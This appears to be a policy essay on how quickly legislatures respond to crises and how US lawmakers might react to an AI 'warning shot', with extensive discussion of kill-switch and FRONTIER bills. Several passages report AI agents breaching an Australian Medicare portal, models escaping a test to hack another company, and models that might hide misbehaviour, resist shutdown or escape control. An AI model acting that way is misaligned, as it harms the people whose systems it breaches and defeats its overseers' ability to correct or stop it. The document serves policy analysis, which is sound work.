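In April 2025 the British government feared that British Steel would close its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, in northern England. Ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter recess. On Saturday, April 12, both houses passed a law that lets a minister direct how steel companies use their plants, according to PoliticsHome's *Bill To Save British Steel Passes In One Day*. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that a government had last recalled Parliament to sit on a Saturday in 1982, at the start of the Falklands War.

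A British government with a majority in the House of Commons is almost the country's only veto player. Its MPs nearly always vote with it, and the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. Ministers don't need a supermajority like the 60 votes it takes to end a filibuster in the US Senate. If veto-player theory is right, governments like this should pass bolder emergency laws than Congress does, and pass them faster.

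### Parliaments in a hurry

Britain enacted its main pandemic law on March 25, 2020, after only four sitting days, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. PoliticsHome's *Emergency powers to tackle coronavirus spread become law* reported that both houses passed it without a vote. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE, a human rights group, told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that he knew of no case in 20 or 30 years when Parliament had refused to fast-track a bill.

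New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber. On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and killed 51 people. Six days later the government used an existing power to tighten controls on some semi-automatic weapons, and on April 1 it introduced a bill to ban most semi-automatics. The bill became law on April 11 (Firearms Safety Authority, *2019 firearms law changes*). The vote was 119 to 1, and the one opponent, David Seymour of the small ACT party, objected to the haste (JURIST, *New Zealand gun restrictions pass parliament*, 2019). More than 13,000 people sent written comments, but gun owners had only one day to speak to the committee considering the bill (Al Jazeera, *New Zealand passes gun law reform in wake of Christchurch attack*).

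Germany's government announced a bank rescue of about €500 billion on Monday, October 13, 2008. By Friday both chambers had approved it and the president had signed it, as DW's *Rescue Plan Approved* (2008) reported. The lower house voted 476 to 99. The upper house, which represents the state governments, was unanimous, although some state premiers had complained about bearing 35 percent of the cost, according to Khaleej Times' *Germany adopts 480 bln euro bank bail-out*.

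The table counts the days from the publication of each proposal to the day it became law, with two American laws for comparison.

| Law | Proposal published | Became law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| British steel law | April 12, 2025 | April 12, 2025 | 0 |
| German bank rescue | October 13, 2008 | October 17, 2008 | 4 |
| British Coronavirus Act | March 19, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 6 |
| US CARES Act | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 |
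| New Zealand gun law | April 1, 2019 | April 11, 2019 | 10 |
| US bank rescue | September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 |

In a crisis, Congress can pass laws almost as fast as a parliament. The British and American pandemic bills were introduced on the same day, and Congress finished two days after Parliament, despite two failed cloture votes. Germany also passed its rescue quickly, although two rival parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, governed together and either could have stopped it. In all these cases the main parties thought doing nothing was worse than acting, and the number of veto players matters much less when they agree on that.

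Gun laws allow a better comparison, because parties often fight over them. New Zealand's law took 27 days from the attack and the American law took 32 days from the Uvalde shooting, but their content differed. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons, whereas two days after Uvalde, Republican negotiators ruled out banning any type of weapon.

This is the bolder law the theory predicts, but having few veto players can't be the main reason for it. The largest opposition party voted for the ban, so it would easily have passed under a 60 percent rule too. New Zealand also had few veto players in the years before the attack, yet Menon (2019), in *New Zealand's parliament has voted 119-1 to change its gun laws*, called the reform the first substantial change in decades.

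### An AI incident in Australia, and Europe's emergency clause

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the company told the government in September. By September 25 ministers were planning new AI laws that would start in 2027 and might require companies to report such breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of Parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

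On November 10 the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it would be able to penalize companies that break mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is that agencies consider criminal law reforms, which could include an offense of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm.

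Australia responded more firmly than Washington, but not with emergency legislation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor and treated it as a reason for new laws rather than a crisis. He had announced a move away from voluntary AI rules on July 15, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, about two months before the government learned of the breach. The incident probably strengthened a policy that was already changing, as Birkland found disasters usually do. Albanese's party needs other parties' votes in the Senate, so the Senate could still block the plan.

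China's leadership faces even fewer checks, so it can legislate quickly, and it has started planning before any disaster. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues judge in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that China's measures to prevent an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped, because existing rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security.

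The European Union normally legislates slowly. The European Commission, its executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, after both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, had agreed to it. Article 122 of the EU's treaty lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without a vote in Parliament if the economic situation calls for it, especially if supplies of products such as energy run short. Approval takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

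In July 2022, as Russia cut gas deliveries, the Commission used Article 122 to propose that every member state reduce its gas use by 15 percent. The Council adopted the plan 16 days later, over the opposition of Hungary and Poland. Some single countries act more slowly. But Article 122 excludes Parliament, and after governments used it for €150 billion of defense loans in 2025, Parliament challenged them in court.

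If an AI agent shut down hospitals or power plants across Europe, that could probably count as an economic emergency. A near miss that harmed nobody would be much harder to fit into the article's wording. The EU may also need a new law less often than the United States, because the AI Act already lets the Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, a kind of standing authority that Congress has only debated.

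### Too many veto players, or too few

MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, asked how the number of veto players affected four Southeast Asian governments during the financial crisis of 1997. He counted at least six in Thailand, three in the Philippines and one each in Malaysia and Indonesia. He expected governments with many veto players to be unable to adjust when they need to, which he calls rigidity. He also expected problems with only one, because nothing stops the government from reversing itself and investors therefore don't believe its promises. He calls this volatility.

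Thailand's government was a coalition of six parties, any of which could threaten to leave. In March 1997 the finance minister and the central bank governor ordered ten weak finance companies to raise more capital within 60 days. Several senior members of the government who had interests in some of those companies blocked the plan. The central bank instead kept the companies open with loans, while also spending its reserves to support the currency. The currency collapsed on July 2, and by late July the central bank had lent 430 billion baht to 16 finance companies, about a tenth of the country's annual output.

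MacIntyre says the Thai parties hardly differed in ideology. Each took a distinct position on each issue so that it could demand spending for its supporters in return for its votes. This obstruction was almost entirely partisan, and it continued during a national emergency. In October the finance minister resigned when the government withdrew a petrol tax three days after announcing it.

The Philippine president could cut spending on his own, and he ordered a 25 percent cut in most departments' nonpersonnel budgets. He needed Congress to pass an income tax reform, which missed several deadlines before it passed in December. Indonesia's President Suharto faced no such delay. In November 1997 his government closed 16 banks to reassure investors, but it then let one of Suharto's sons reopen his bank under a different name.

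Investment fell least in the Philippines and most in Indonesia, with Thailand and Malaysia in between. That fits a U-shaped curve, but only one country supports the curve's low point, and four cases could fit many other explanations. The Philippines, for instance, had less short-term foreign debt than Thailand. MacIntyre concedes that so small a sample can't strongly demonstrate anything. He also measured how investors reacted, and they care about predictability more than a government facing a dangerous AI system might. His description of volatility is still useful because the president's handling of AI in 2026 looked a lot like it.

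### What haste costs

The Lords inquiry found more than 30 bills that British governments had rushed through Parliament in about 20 years. Witnesses said ministers often wanted to be seen doing something. Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, recalled that Roy Jenkins, a former home secretary, thought the best headline of his career was "Jenkins acts", which didn't mention what he had done.

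The largest group of bills dealt with the Northern Ireland peace process and devolution, but the committee's first case study was a series of terrorism laws. After the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, Parliament passed a temporary law that was due to lapse after six months. Governments renewed it year after year, and a permanent law in 2000 kept many of its powers. In 1998, after a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Parliament returned from recess and in two days passed a law that let courts rely on a senior police officer's opinion that someone belonged to a banned group. Ten years later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no case that had used the law.

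Rushed laws also attract unrelated provisions. Chilcot told the committee that officials find it nearly irresistible to add a few ideas they already had in reserve. Britain's 2001 terrorism law included a broad power to freeze assets, which the government used in 2008 against a failing Icelandic bank. An AI bill written in a panic could easily include powers over the internet or encryption that some ministry had wanted for years.

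The Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is Britain's standard example of a bad rushed law. Ministers asked the Commons to debate it from the evening until about four in the morning, and years of court cases followed over which dogs it covered. Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, blamed later amendments that let owners appeal, and asked what people would have said to him if another child had died while he waited.

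The evidence that haste itself produces bad laws is weaker than critics of rushed laws suggest. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the committee that rushed laws are invariably bad, but when members asked for examples, its witness could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act as unworkable. Many ordinary laws are bad too, and nobody has systematically compared them with rushed ones. Some errors are also easy to fix. In 2020 the English lockdown rules banned people from leaving home without a reasonable excuse but did not clearly stop them from staying out once they had left. Ministers corrected the wording within a month, as Sinclair explained for the Legal Action Group.

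The UK government agreed by 2010 to explain in writing why any fast-tracked bill was urgent, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). But the committee later called the routine rushing of Northern Ireland bills "constitutionally unacceptable", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*. The filibuster helps the United States avoid some of the mistakes of rushed lawmaking. If a serious AI incident leaves only weeks to respond, though, a flawed law that officials can amend may be better than a careful one that arrives too late.

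### One-party states

In many US states, as in Britain, fewer actors can block a bill than in Washington. One party holds both chambers and the governorship in most states, and few state senates need a supermajority to end debate. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

Two state laws deal directly with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Zhang and colleagues note that, despite a presidential order in December 2025, overriding these laws would generally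 take an act of Congress.

One-party control didn't make these laws easy to enact. In 2024 California's Democratic-controlled legislature approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state was responding to a disaster, so these cases are weak evidence of how fast a state could act in an emergency.

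Neither law lets a state order a model out of service. In the invented hospital case, if nobody's life was in danger, the developer might not have to report the incident to California within a day. Bullock also argues that states can't match the federal government's experience in writing and enforcing technical rules. He says California can't realistically require more than a bare minimum, citing the AI company xAI, which complies by publishing a cursory plan. Illinois has passed a law that requires outside audits, but the companies will choose and pay their auditors.

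Governors have emergency powers, and in March 2020 many used them to close businesses without waiting for their legislatures. A governor might try to close a data center the same way, but the model could keep running in another state or country. California is the state best placed to act because most of the leading American developers are based there. For other states, the incident reports are probably the most useful part of these laws.

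### What a president can do alone

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Without a vote in Congress, the executive branch had used an improvised version of the power that the hypothetical hospital bill would have created to take a model out of service.

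The order was the second of three changes of course in a month. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for developers to share new models with the government before release. The order came less than two weeks later and also barred the release of OpenAI's latest model. At the end of June, officials lifted the restrictions on both companies. Policy shifted again with the president's "hoax" post in September and the later demand that developers hire safety auditors.

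Export controls are also a poor fit for this purpose. Bullock calls the legal basis of the June order potentially questionable and points out that Anthropic had no chance to contest it first. Because the order depended on foreigners using the model, it would have had little effect on a model that a company used only internally. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from such internal use.

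Other laws give the president more powers in an emergency, but Congress did not write them with AI in mind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A faulty AI agent made by an American company might not qualify. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from industry and make companies give priority to government orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make AI developers report their safety tests, but President Trump canceled the order in 2025. The act is meant to get companies to produce things, so using it to stop a company's work would stretch its purpose.

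In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 act doesn't let a president impose tariffs, although it allows the president to "regulate" imports. The ruling didn't affect the power to block foreign transactions, but it suggests that the justices won't easily read a large new power into a few general words. Their 2024 decision against the ban on bump stocks suggested the same. A president who claimed that an old statute allowed a halt to all training of large AI models would probably lose in court.

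Even if a president would probably lose in court, the ruling might come too late to matter much in an emergency. Trump's tariffs had been in force for about a year when the court ruled, whereas the June ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. But courts can move faster. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike and invited Congress to legislate. Congress did nothing, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure. In 2025, British ministers used a statute to do roughly what Truman had tried to do without one.

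Once a president declares an emergency, gridlock favors the president. Congress can end the emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two thirds it needed to override him.

### Would Congress matter in a real crisis?

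The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislatures never really govern in a crisis. Legislators know less than executive officials, can't move as quickly, and don't want the blame if things go wrong. So they hand broad powers to the executive, perhaps with a few conditions, and courts rarely interfere until the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule think public opinion restrains presidents much more than law does. If they are right, partisan obstruction in Congress matters less than it seems, because the president will act and Congress will either approve or do nothing to stop it.

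Emergency laws have often handed decisions to the executive. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized the president to use force against those responsible, with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. The 2008 rescue left the main decisions to the Treasury. The British laws also gave the executive more power. Konstadinides and Marsons (2020), in *Covid-19 and its impact on the constitutional relationship between Government and Parliament*, call a stronger executive "an inevitable feature of fast-track legislation". Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that for many AI risks, executive action will have to come before any comprehensive law.

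But Congress delegated in 2001 and 2008 because the president asked it to, which the president did not do in September 2026. Under Posner and Vermeule's account, the president replaces the 41st senator as the person who can block action, and Congress can force an unwilling president to act only by overriding a veto.

A reluctant president can also reduce support for a law by making a smaller policy change first. In the earlier model of 100 senators, an incident lowered the outcome of existing law to 10, and a bill at 50 then had 70 votes, enough to override a veto. Suppose the president prefers 20 and issues an order that moves the outcome there. Only 65 senators prefer the bill to 20, too few to override a veto, so policy stays at 20. The political scientist William Howell described this use of executive orders in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). The voluntary accord of September 2026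 may have had some of this effect, though it moved policy very little.

Posner and Vermeule could answer that public pressure would force a reluctant president to do more. It very likely would after a disaster with many deaths. Pressure seems to work slowly after incidents like those of 2026, since polls already showed widespread worry in mid-September, before the administration demanded auditors.

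Presidents can also change policy faster than 60 senators can agree. The Trump administration went from voluntary sharing to a ban in less than two weeks, after it learned of a vulnerability in one model. That speed depended on officials finding out about the vulnerability. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a developer who saw the June ban might hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous model, and no federal law required it to. SB 53 does require reports, but they go to California rather than the federal government.

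## Plans that count on rapid lawmaking after a warning shot

Many people who want strict rules for AI expect to win them only after something goes badly wrong. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm predicts a "handful of policy windows" over the next few years in which the US government will have the political will to act, and urges advocates to prepare for them now. Senator Schatz similarly suggested recalling the Senate after an AI catastrophe.

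Advocates picture quite different events. Some imagine a virus that somebody designed with an AI model's help, or an agent that escapes its developer and resists shutdown. Others expect a wave of ransomware after someone releases a free model that can hack as well as the best commercial ones. A few would count mass layoffs or an alarming test result. Whatever the event, the plan depends on six premises:

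1. An incident happens while there is still time to respond.
2. People blame AI for it.
3. Leaders treat it as a reason to restrain AI, rather than to race ahead or spend more on defense.
4. Somebody has a usable bill.
5. The veto players agree to the bill, or officials can act without them.
6. The law is strong enough and takes effect before the next danger.

### An incident in time

The best evidence for the first premise is that incidents are already happening. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and one of the company's agents breached the Medicare portal, and governments had time to respond to both. As companies give agents more work, more failures seem very likely.

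But a failure doesn't always work as a warning. Researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) say a warning event must come early enough and be sudden, surprising and vivid. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, was vivid because drivers had to line up for gasoline, though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 pulled off a technically harder attack, but power returned within hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

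Surprise may be the hardest condition to meet. If each incident is only slightly worse than the last, people get used to them. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. This would have astonished most people ten years earlier, but it caused no worldwide alarm.

A highly capable AI system might also behave well until nobody could stop it, so that its first visible failure came too late for new laws to help. Today's models still misbehave where people can see them, which is somewhat reassuring. But developers can train a model only against misbehavior they detect, and this training may teach some models to hide misbehavior better. If so, advocates who ignore small warnings while waiting for a larger one could miss the clearest evidence they will get.

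### Who gets the blame

It was easy to assign blame for the July incident because OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face. Developers often keep records of what their models do, and an AI agent can be recognized when it works faster than any person could.

A pandemic would be much harder to trace to an AI system. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and nobody could link a virus to a chatbot by studying the virus alone. The developer might have deleted the conversations and would have a reason to keep quiet, and the attacker might have used several accounts. People might also blame someone closer to the harm. In the invented hospital case, patients could easily blame the hospital chain for buying a bad product.

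A duty to keep and report records would help investigators with these cases, but it would not settle how broadly people interpret the findings. Reporters could describe the same incident as one faulty model or as a sign of how the whole industry works, and people tend to keep believing the first plausible account they hear. The developer will probably have the facts before anyone else, so it could give its account first.

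### Restraint or a race

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans took it as a sign that Soviet missiles could soon reach them. Congress responded the next year by creating NASA and funding science education. An AI incident could similarly spur AI development. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, companies would offer better AI for defense, and after an engineered pandemic they would offer AI that designs vaccines. A military that saw a rival's AI-guided drones win every fight would want its own.

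Fear of a rival can also lead to restraint. Less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19. The three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis sped up an existing effort.

Sputnik suggested that a rival was ahead, while the Cuban crisis suggested that both sides could lose control of events. An AI system that escaped its developer would be more like the Cuban crisis, and a Chinese AI attack on American banks would be more like Sputnik. The two cases give a reason to expect more restraint after an accident than after an attack, though they can't establish a rule. The June 2026 ban on Fable 5 is a small counterexample, because fear of hacking led an administration that disliked regulation to restrain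 an American company.

### A usable bill

According to gabsherm, the content of crisis laws comes "almost entirely" from proposals written beforehand. The AI bills of July 2026 support this. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the sponsors released the bill two days after the disclosure and cited the hack as a reason for it.

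"Almost entirely" is too strong, though, since Congress added a great deal to the Treasury's request in 2008. A prepared proposal doesn't guarantee speed either. Another of gabsherm's examples, a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, drew heavily on recommendations a federal commission published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020. Congress didn't pass it until March 2022.

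The bill that is ready after a warning shot may also be the wrong one. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and thinks industry is much better prepared than safety advocates. Hashim warned that the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating could use up the opportunity to legislate and prevent stronger rules later.

Advocates also disagree among themselves about whether to support a law that restricts only the release of AI models. Some fear that developers would go on training stronger models in private, where outsiders would learn less about them. Others would welcome such a law because a company that can't sell its models has less money and less reason to train them.

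Some advocates want to write plans in advance to avoid having these arguments in the middle of a crisis. One proposal is a checklist for a "February 2020" moment, named after the weeks before COVID-19 dominated American politics. Each AI policy organization would choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely, list the tasks it would start at once, and update the list twice a year. It would then work backward to find what it should have done earlier, such as getting to know the staff of the right committees. A related idea is a playbook that would assign work for the first 72 hours, first week and first month after an incident, including who explains the event to the public, who briefs legislators and which bad proposals to oppose.

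These plans would save time, but they can't replace trust. gabsherm acknowledges that the ideas behind the three crisis laws in the essay came through relationships inside government, so those laws are weak evidence of how much outside advocates can achieve. An organization that declares a crisis too early could also lose the credibility it would need in a real one.

### Agreement, or a way around it

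The bank rescue and the CARES Act show that both parties can agree within weeks when they see the same harm. Some Republicans have also moved toward AI rules since the summer. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated could still veto a law. The federal officials who might act without Congress work for the same president, so executive action is likely to fail as a fallback in the cases where advocates need it most.

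### A law that works soon enough

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the bills in Congress. One of its sponsors, Don Beyer, wants Congress to act "swiftly" and "get it right" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft shows how hard it is to do both. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the commerce secretary order a halt to dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If an incident happened on January 15, 2027, and Congress passed the bill as quickly as it passed the Uvalde law, those measures would begin in August 2028.

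The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, had shorter delays. It gave officials 180 days to write the main regulations and large developers at least a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. Even that schedule may have been optimistic. One critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and somebody has to set up and staff that office before it can write any rules.

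Some delay is reasonable. An agency has to hire people who can evaluate advanced models, and courts are more likely to strike down rules that officials wrote without hearing objections. The law on reporting cyberattacks gave the agency in charge up to three and a half years to finish its rules. Congress could shorten the wait by letting officials issue temporary rules at once, or by starting with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already tests AI models.

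Whether the law is strong enough depends on which risks one worries about. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act is the first bill that would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. People who think safety requires an international halt would still call it inadequate, while someone mainly worried about hospital software might be satisfied with a reporting duty.

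### Six steps at 80 percent

If the six premises are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent (0.8⁶). Someone who considers each premise likely may therefore be too confident about the plan.

The premises are related, mostly in a way that helps the plan. A severe incident is more likely to alarm leaders, persuade reluctant senators and produce a strong law. Suppose half of all incidents are severe, and each premise has a 95 percent chance of holding after a severe incident and 65 percent after a mild one. Each premise still has an 80 percent chance on average, but the chance that all six hold is 41 percent, up from 26 percent if they were independent. The plan works 74 percent of the time after a severe incident and about 8 percent after a mild one, so nearly all of its successes follow severe incidents.

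Some premises make others less likely to hold. Early incidents may be too mild to convince anyone, and by the time one is terrible enough to convince everyone, it may be too late. If 20 percent of incidents come too late, another 20 percent are too mild, and none are both, then 60 percent are both early and severe enough, slightly less than the 64 percent expected if timing and severity were independent.

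The answer also depends on what the person means by 80 percent. If it is the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that they all succeed is 26 percent, however closely the steps are related. People who picture a clear and frightening AI disaster when they estimate how the Senate would vote are already assuming that several earlier steps succeeded.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a plan look worse than it is, because almost anything seems unlikely when divided into enough steps. A forecaster who did this for the bank rescue in August 2008 would probably have got a low number too. There may also be several incidents. If three incidents each had an independent 26 percent chance of leading to an adequate law, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 60 percent. The true figure would be lower because the same president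 and the same dispute over state laws could block the response to all three.

Advocates can't do much about when an incident happens, but they can change some of the later steps. Raising one premise from 80 to 95 percent increases the combined chance of all the premises only from 26 to 31 percent. But if Congress had already given officials the power to stop a dangerous model, and they were ready to use it, the plan would need only the first three premises, which have a combined chance of 51 percent.

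### The case against waiting

Some critics think advocates should stop planning around a warning shot and press for laws now. They say a useful warning may never come, and they dislike hoping for an event that would probably kill people. Public concern about AI grew quickly in 2026 without any catastrophe. The critics also argue that oil spills and shootings are poor comparisons because a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including the legislators. They think legislators who understood the danger would treat it like the threat of war and act before anyone died. As an example, they note that governments understood the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

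The American government responded to that insight by building the bomb. The treaties that limited nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima, and most came after the Cuban missile crisis. The argument also assumes that legislators can believe in the danger without seeing it, which the president and many of his allies refused to do in September.

Still, the critics are right that pressing for a law now does little harm, since supporters can reuse a failed bill in the next crisis. The exception is when a weak law passes. If Congress enacted a modest reporting duty in 2027, some members would think Congress had already dealt with AI, and advocates might have a harder time getting a vote on anything stronger.

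### What Congress could arrange in advance

The table compares five remedies by the veto players they deal with and by when those players have to agree.

| Remedy | Whose resistance it reduces | When they must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill drafted in advance | Nobody's directly, though it can settle disputes early | After the incident | Opponents can still block it |
| Standing authority | Both chambers of Congress | Before the incident | Officials may not use it, or may misuse it |
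| Fast-track procedure | Committee chairs and the Senate minority | Before the incident, then by simple majority or not at all | Congress has to give up control over an unknown future measure |
| Sunset clause | Members who fear a permanent law | Before or after the incident | The law may lapse when it is still needed |
| Must-pass bill | Senate minority, schedulers and sometimes the president | When the bill comes due | The date may be months away |

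None of these works well against a president who wants no restrictions. Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill comes closest, because the president would have to veto soldiers' pay or government funding to stop it.

### When officials could order a shutdown

Two of the bills from July 2026 show how Congress might grant standing authority. The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The FRONTIER text gave the secretary of commerce a similar power, but the conditions for using it are very different.

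| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An incident has already occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Size of harm | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or no harm at all if a model resists shutdown, hides its actions or escapes control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
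| Models covered | Trained with more than $100 million of computing | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Length of an order | No set limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |

Under FRONTIER's definitions, the secretary can act before anyone dies, but must find a foreseeable risk of harm on the scale the bill specifies. A warning shot might not meet this condition if it reveals a smaller risk, or a large one that officials can't yet demonstrate. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, which gives investigators up to 45 days to gather better evidence.

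The July text also required the harm to come from a single incident. If an AI agent stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. Falls in share prices didn't count as damage to property, so a stock market crash caused by an AI system might not qualify. Officials could raise the computing threshold as technology changed but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

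The Kill Switch Act's lower bar would cover more cases. In the invented hospital incident, an agent acted against its operator's wishes in a setting where patients could be hurt, which probably meets the bill's definition of a loss of control. Under the FRONTIER text, the secretary would have had to find that a similar failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once. But the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident its sponsors cited, because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing" and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's systems.

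The bill also defines a loss of control as a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that might include a customer-service agent that is told to keep calls short and starts hanging up on people. Orders would have to be proportionate to the incident, but a secretary who wanted to punish a company could easily find a reason to issue one. The company could ask the same secretary to reconsider, but the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, though the order would normally stay in force in the meantime.

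The FRONTIER text had more safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each order had to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary had to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. But courts generally could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. Foreign governments also have reason to worry about American shutdown powers, since many of their citizens and companies use American models. POLITICO reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

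Officials may also fail to use a power they have. Under both bills, a secretary "may" act, and the president can fire either secretary. Under the FRONTIER text, the independent organizations that check the largest developers would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary would not have to act. The text would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds by other means. That would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, but it would leave the decision to a single office.

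Congress could instead reverse the default, so that after an incident above a set size the model would go offline automatically unless the secretary certified that it was safe. Neither July text did this, and a good argument against it is that switching off a model that hospitals and banks depend on could do more damage than the original fault. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem by directing officials to consider milder steps, such as disabling one capability or moving users back to an earlier version.

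### Limiting the chance to say no

Congress reversed the default when it wanted to close military bases. Members had spent years protecting the bases in their own districts. In 1990 they passed a law requiring an independent commission to draw up one list of closures, which the president could accept or reject only as a whole. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to stop that year's list.

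A similar AI law could let a commission prepare emergency restrictions that would take effect after an incident unless Congress passed a resolution blocking them. A milder version would guarantee a Senate vote within ten days, bar amendments and require only a simple majority, much as Congress has done for trade agreements. Under that rule, Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill would not have prevented a vote, and 41 senators could not have filibustered the bill.

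Base closures were an easier case because most members wanted the savings and objected mainly to losing their own base. Members disagree about whether to restrict AI at all, so they may not want to bind themselves. The procedure would need 60 Senate votes to become law, and Republicans would be giving up the filibuster on this subject just as Democrats took over the Senate. Starting it in 2029, when nobody knows who will hold the majority, would be fairer but would leave two years uncovered. Either chamber could also drop the procedure later by changing its own rules.

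A sunset clause makes a law easier for reluctant members to support because the law ends unless Congress renews it. But it also lets opponents end the law by blocking renewal. In March 2020, three surveillance powers, two of which dated from the Patriot Act, lapsed when the House and Senate couldn't agree on how to change them. An AI safety law with a sunset clause would face the same problem, perhaps after several quiet years in which members had forgotten why they passed it.

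For supporters of strict rules, the most useful sunset clause might be one on preemption. If preemption expired but the federal safety rules did not, developers would have to go back to Congress for a new law to keep states from regulating them, and offer something in return. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, limited its main preemption clause to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's July text set no end date for preemption.

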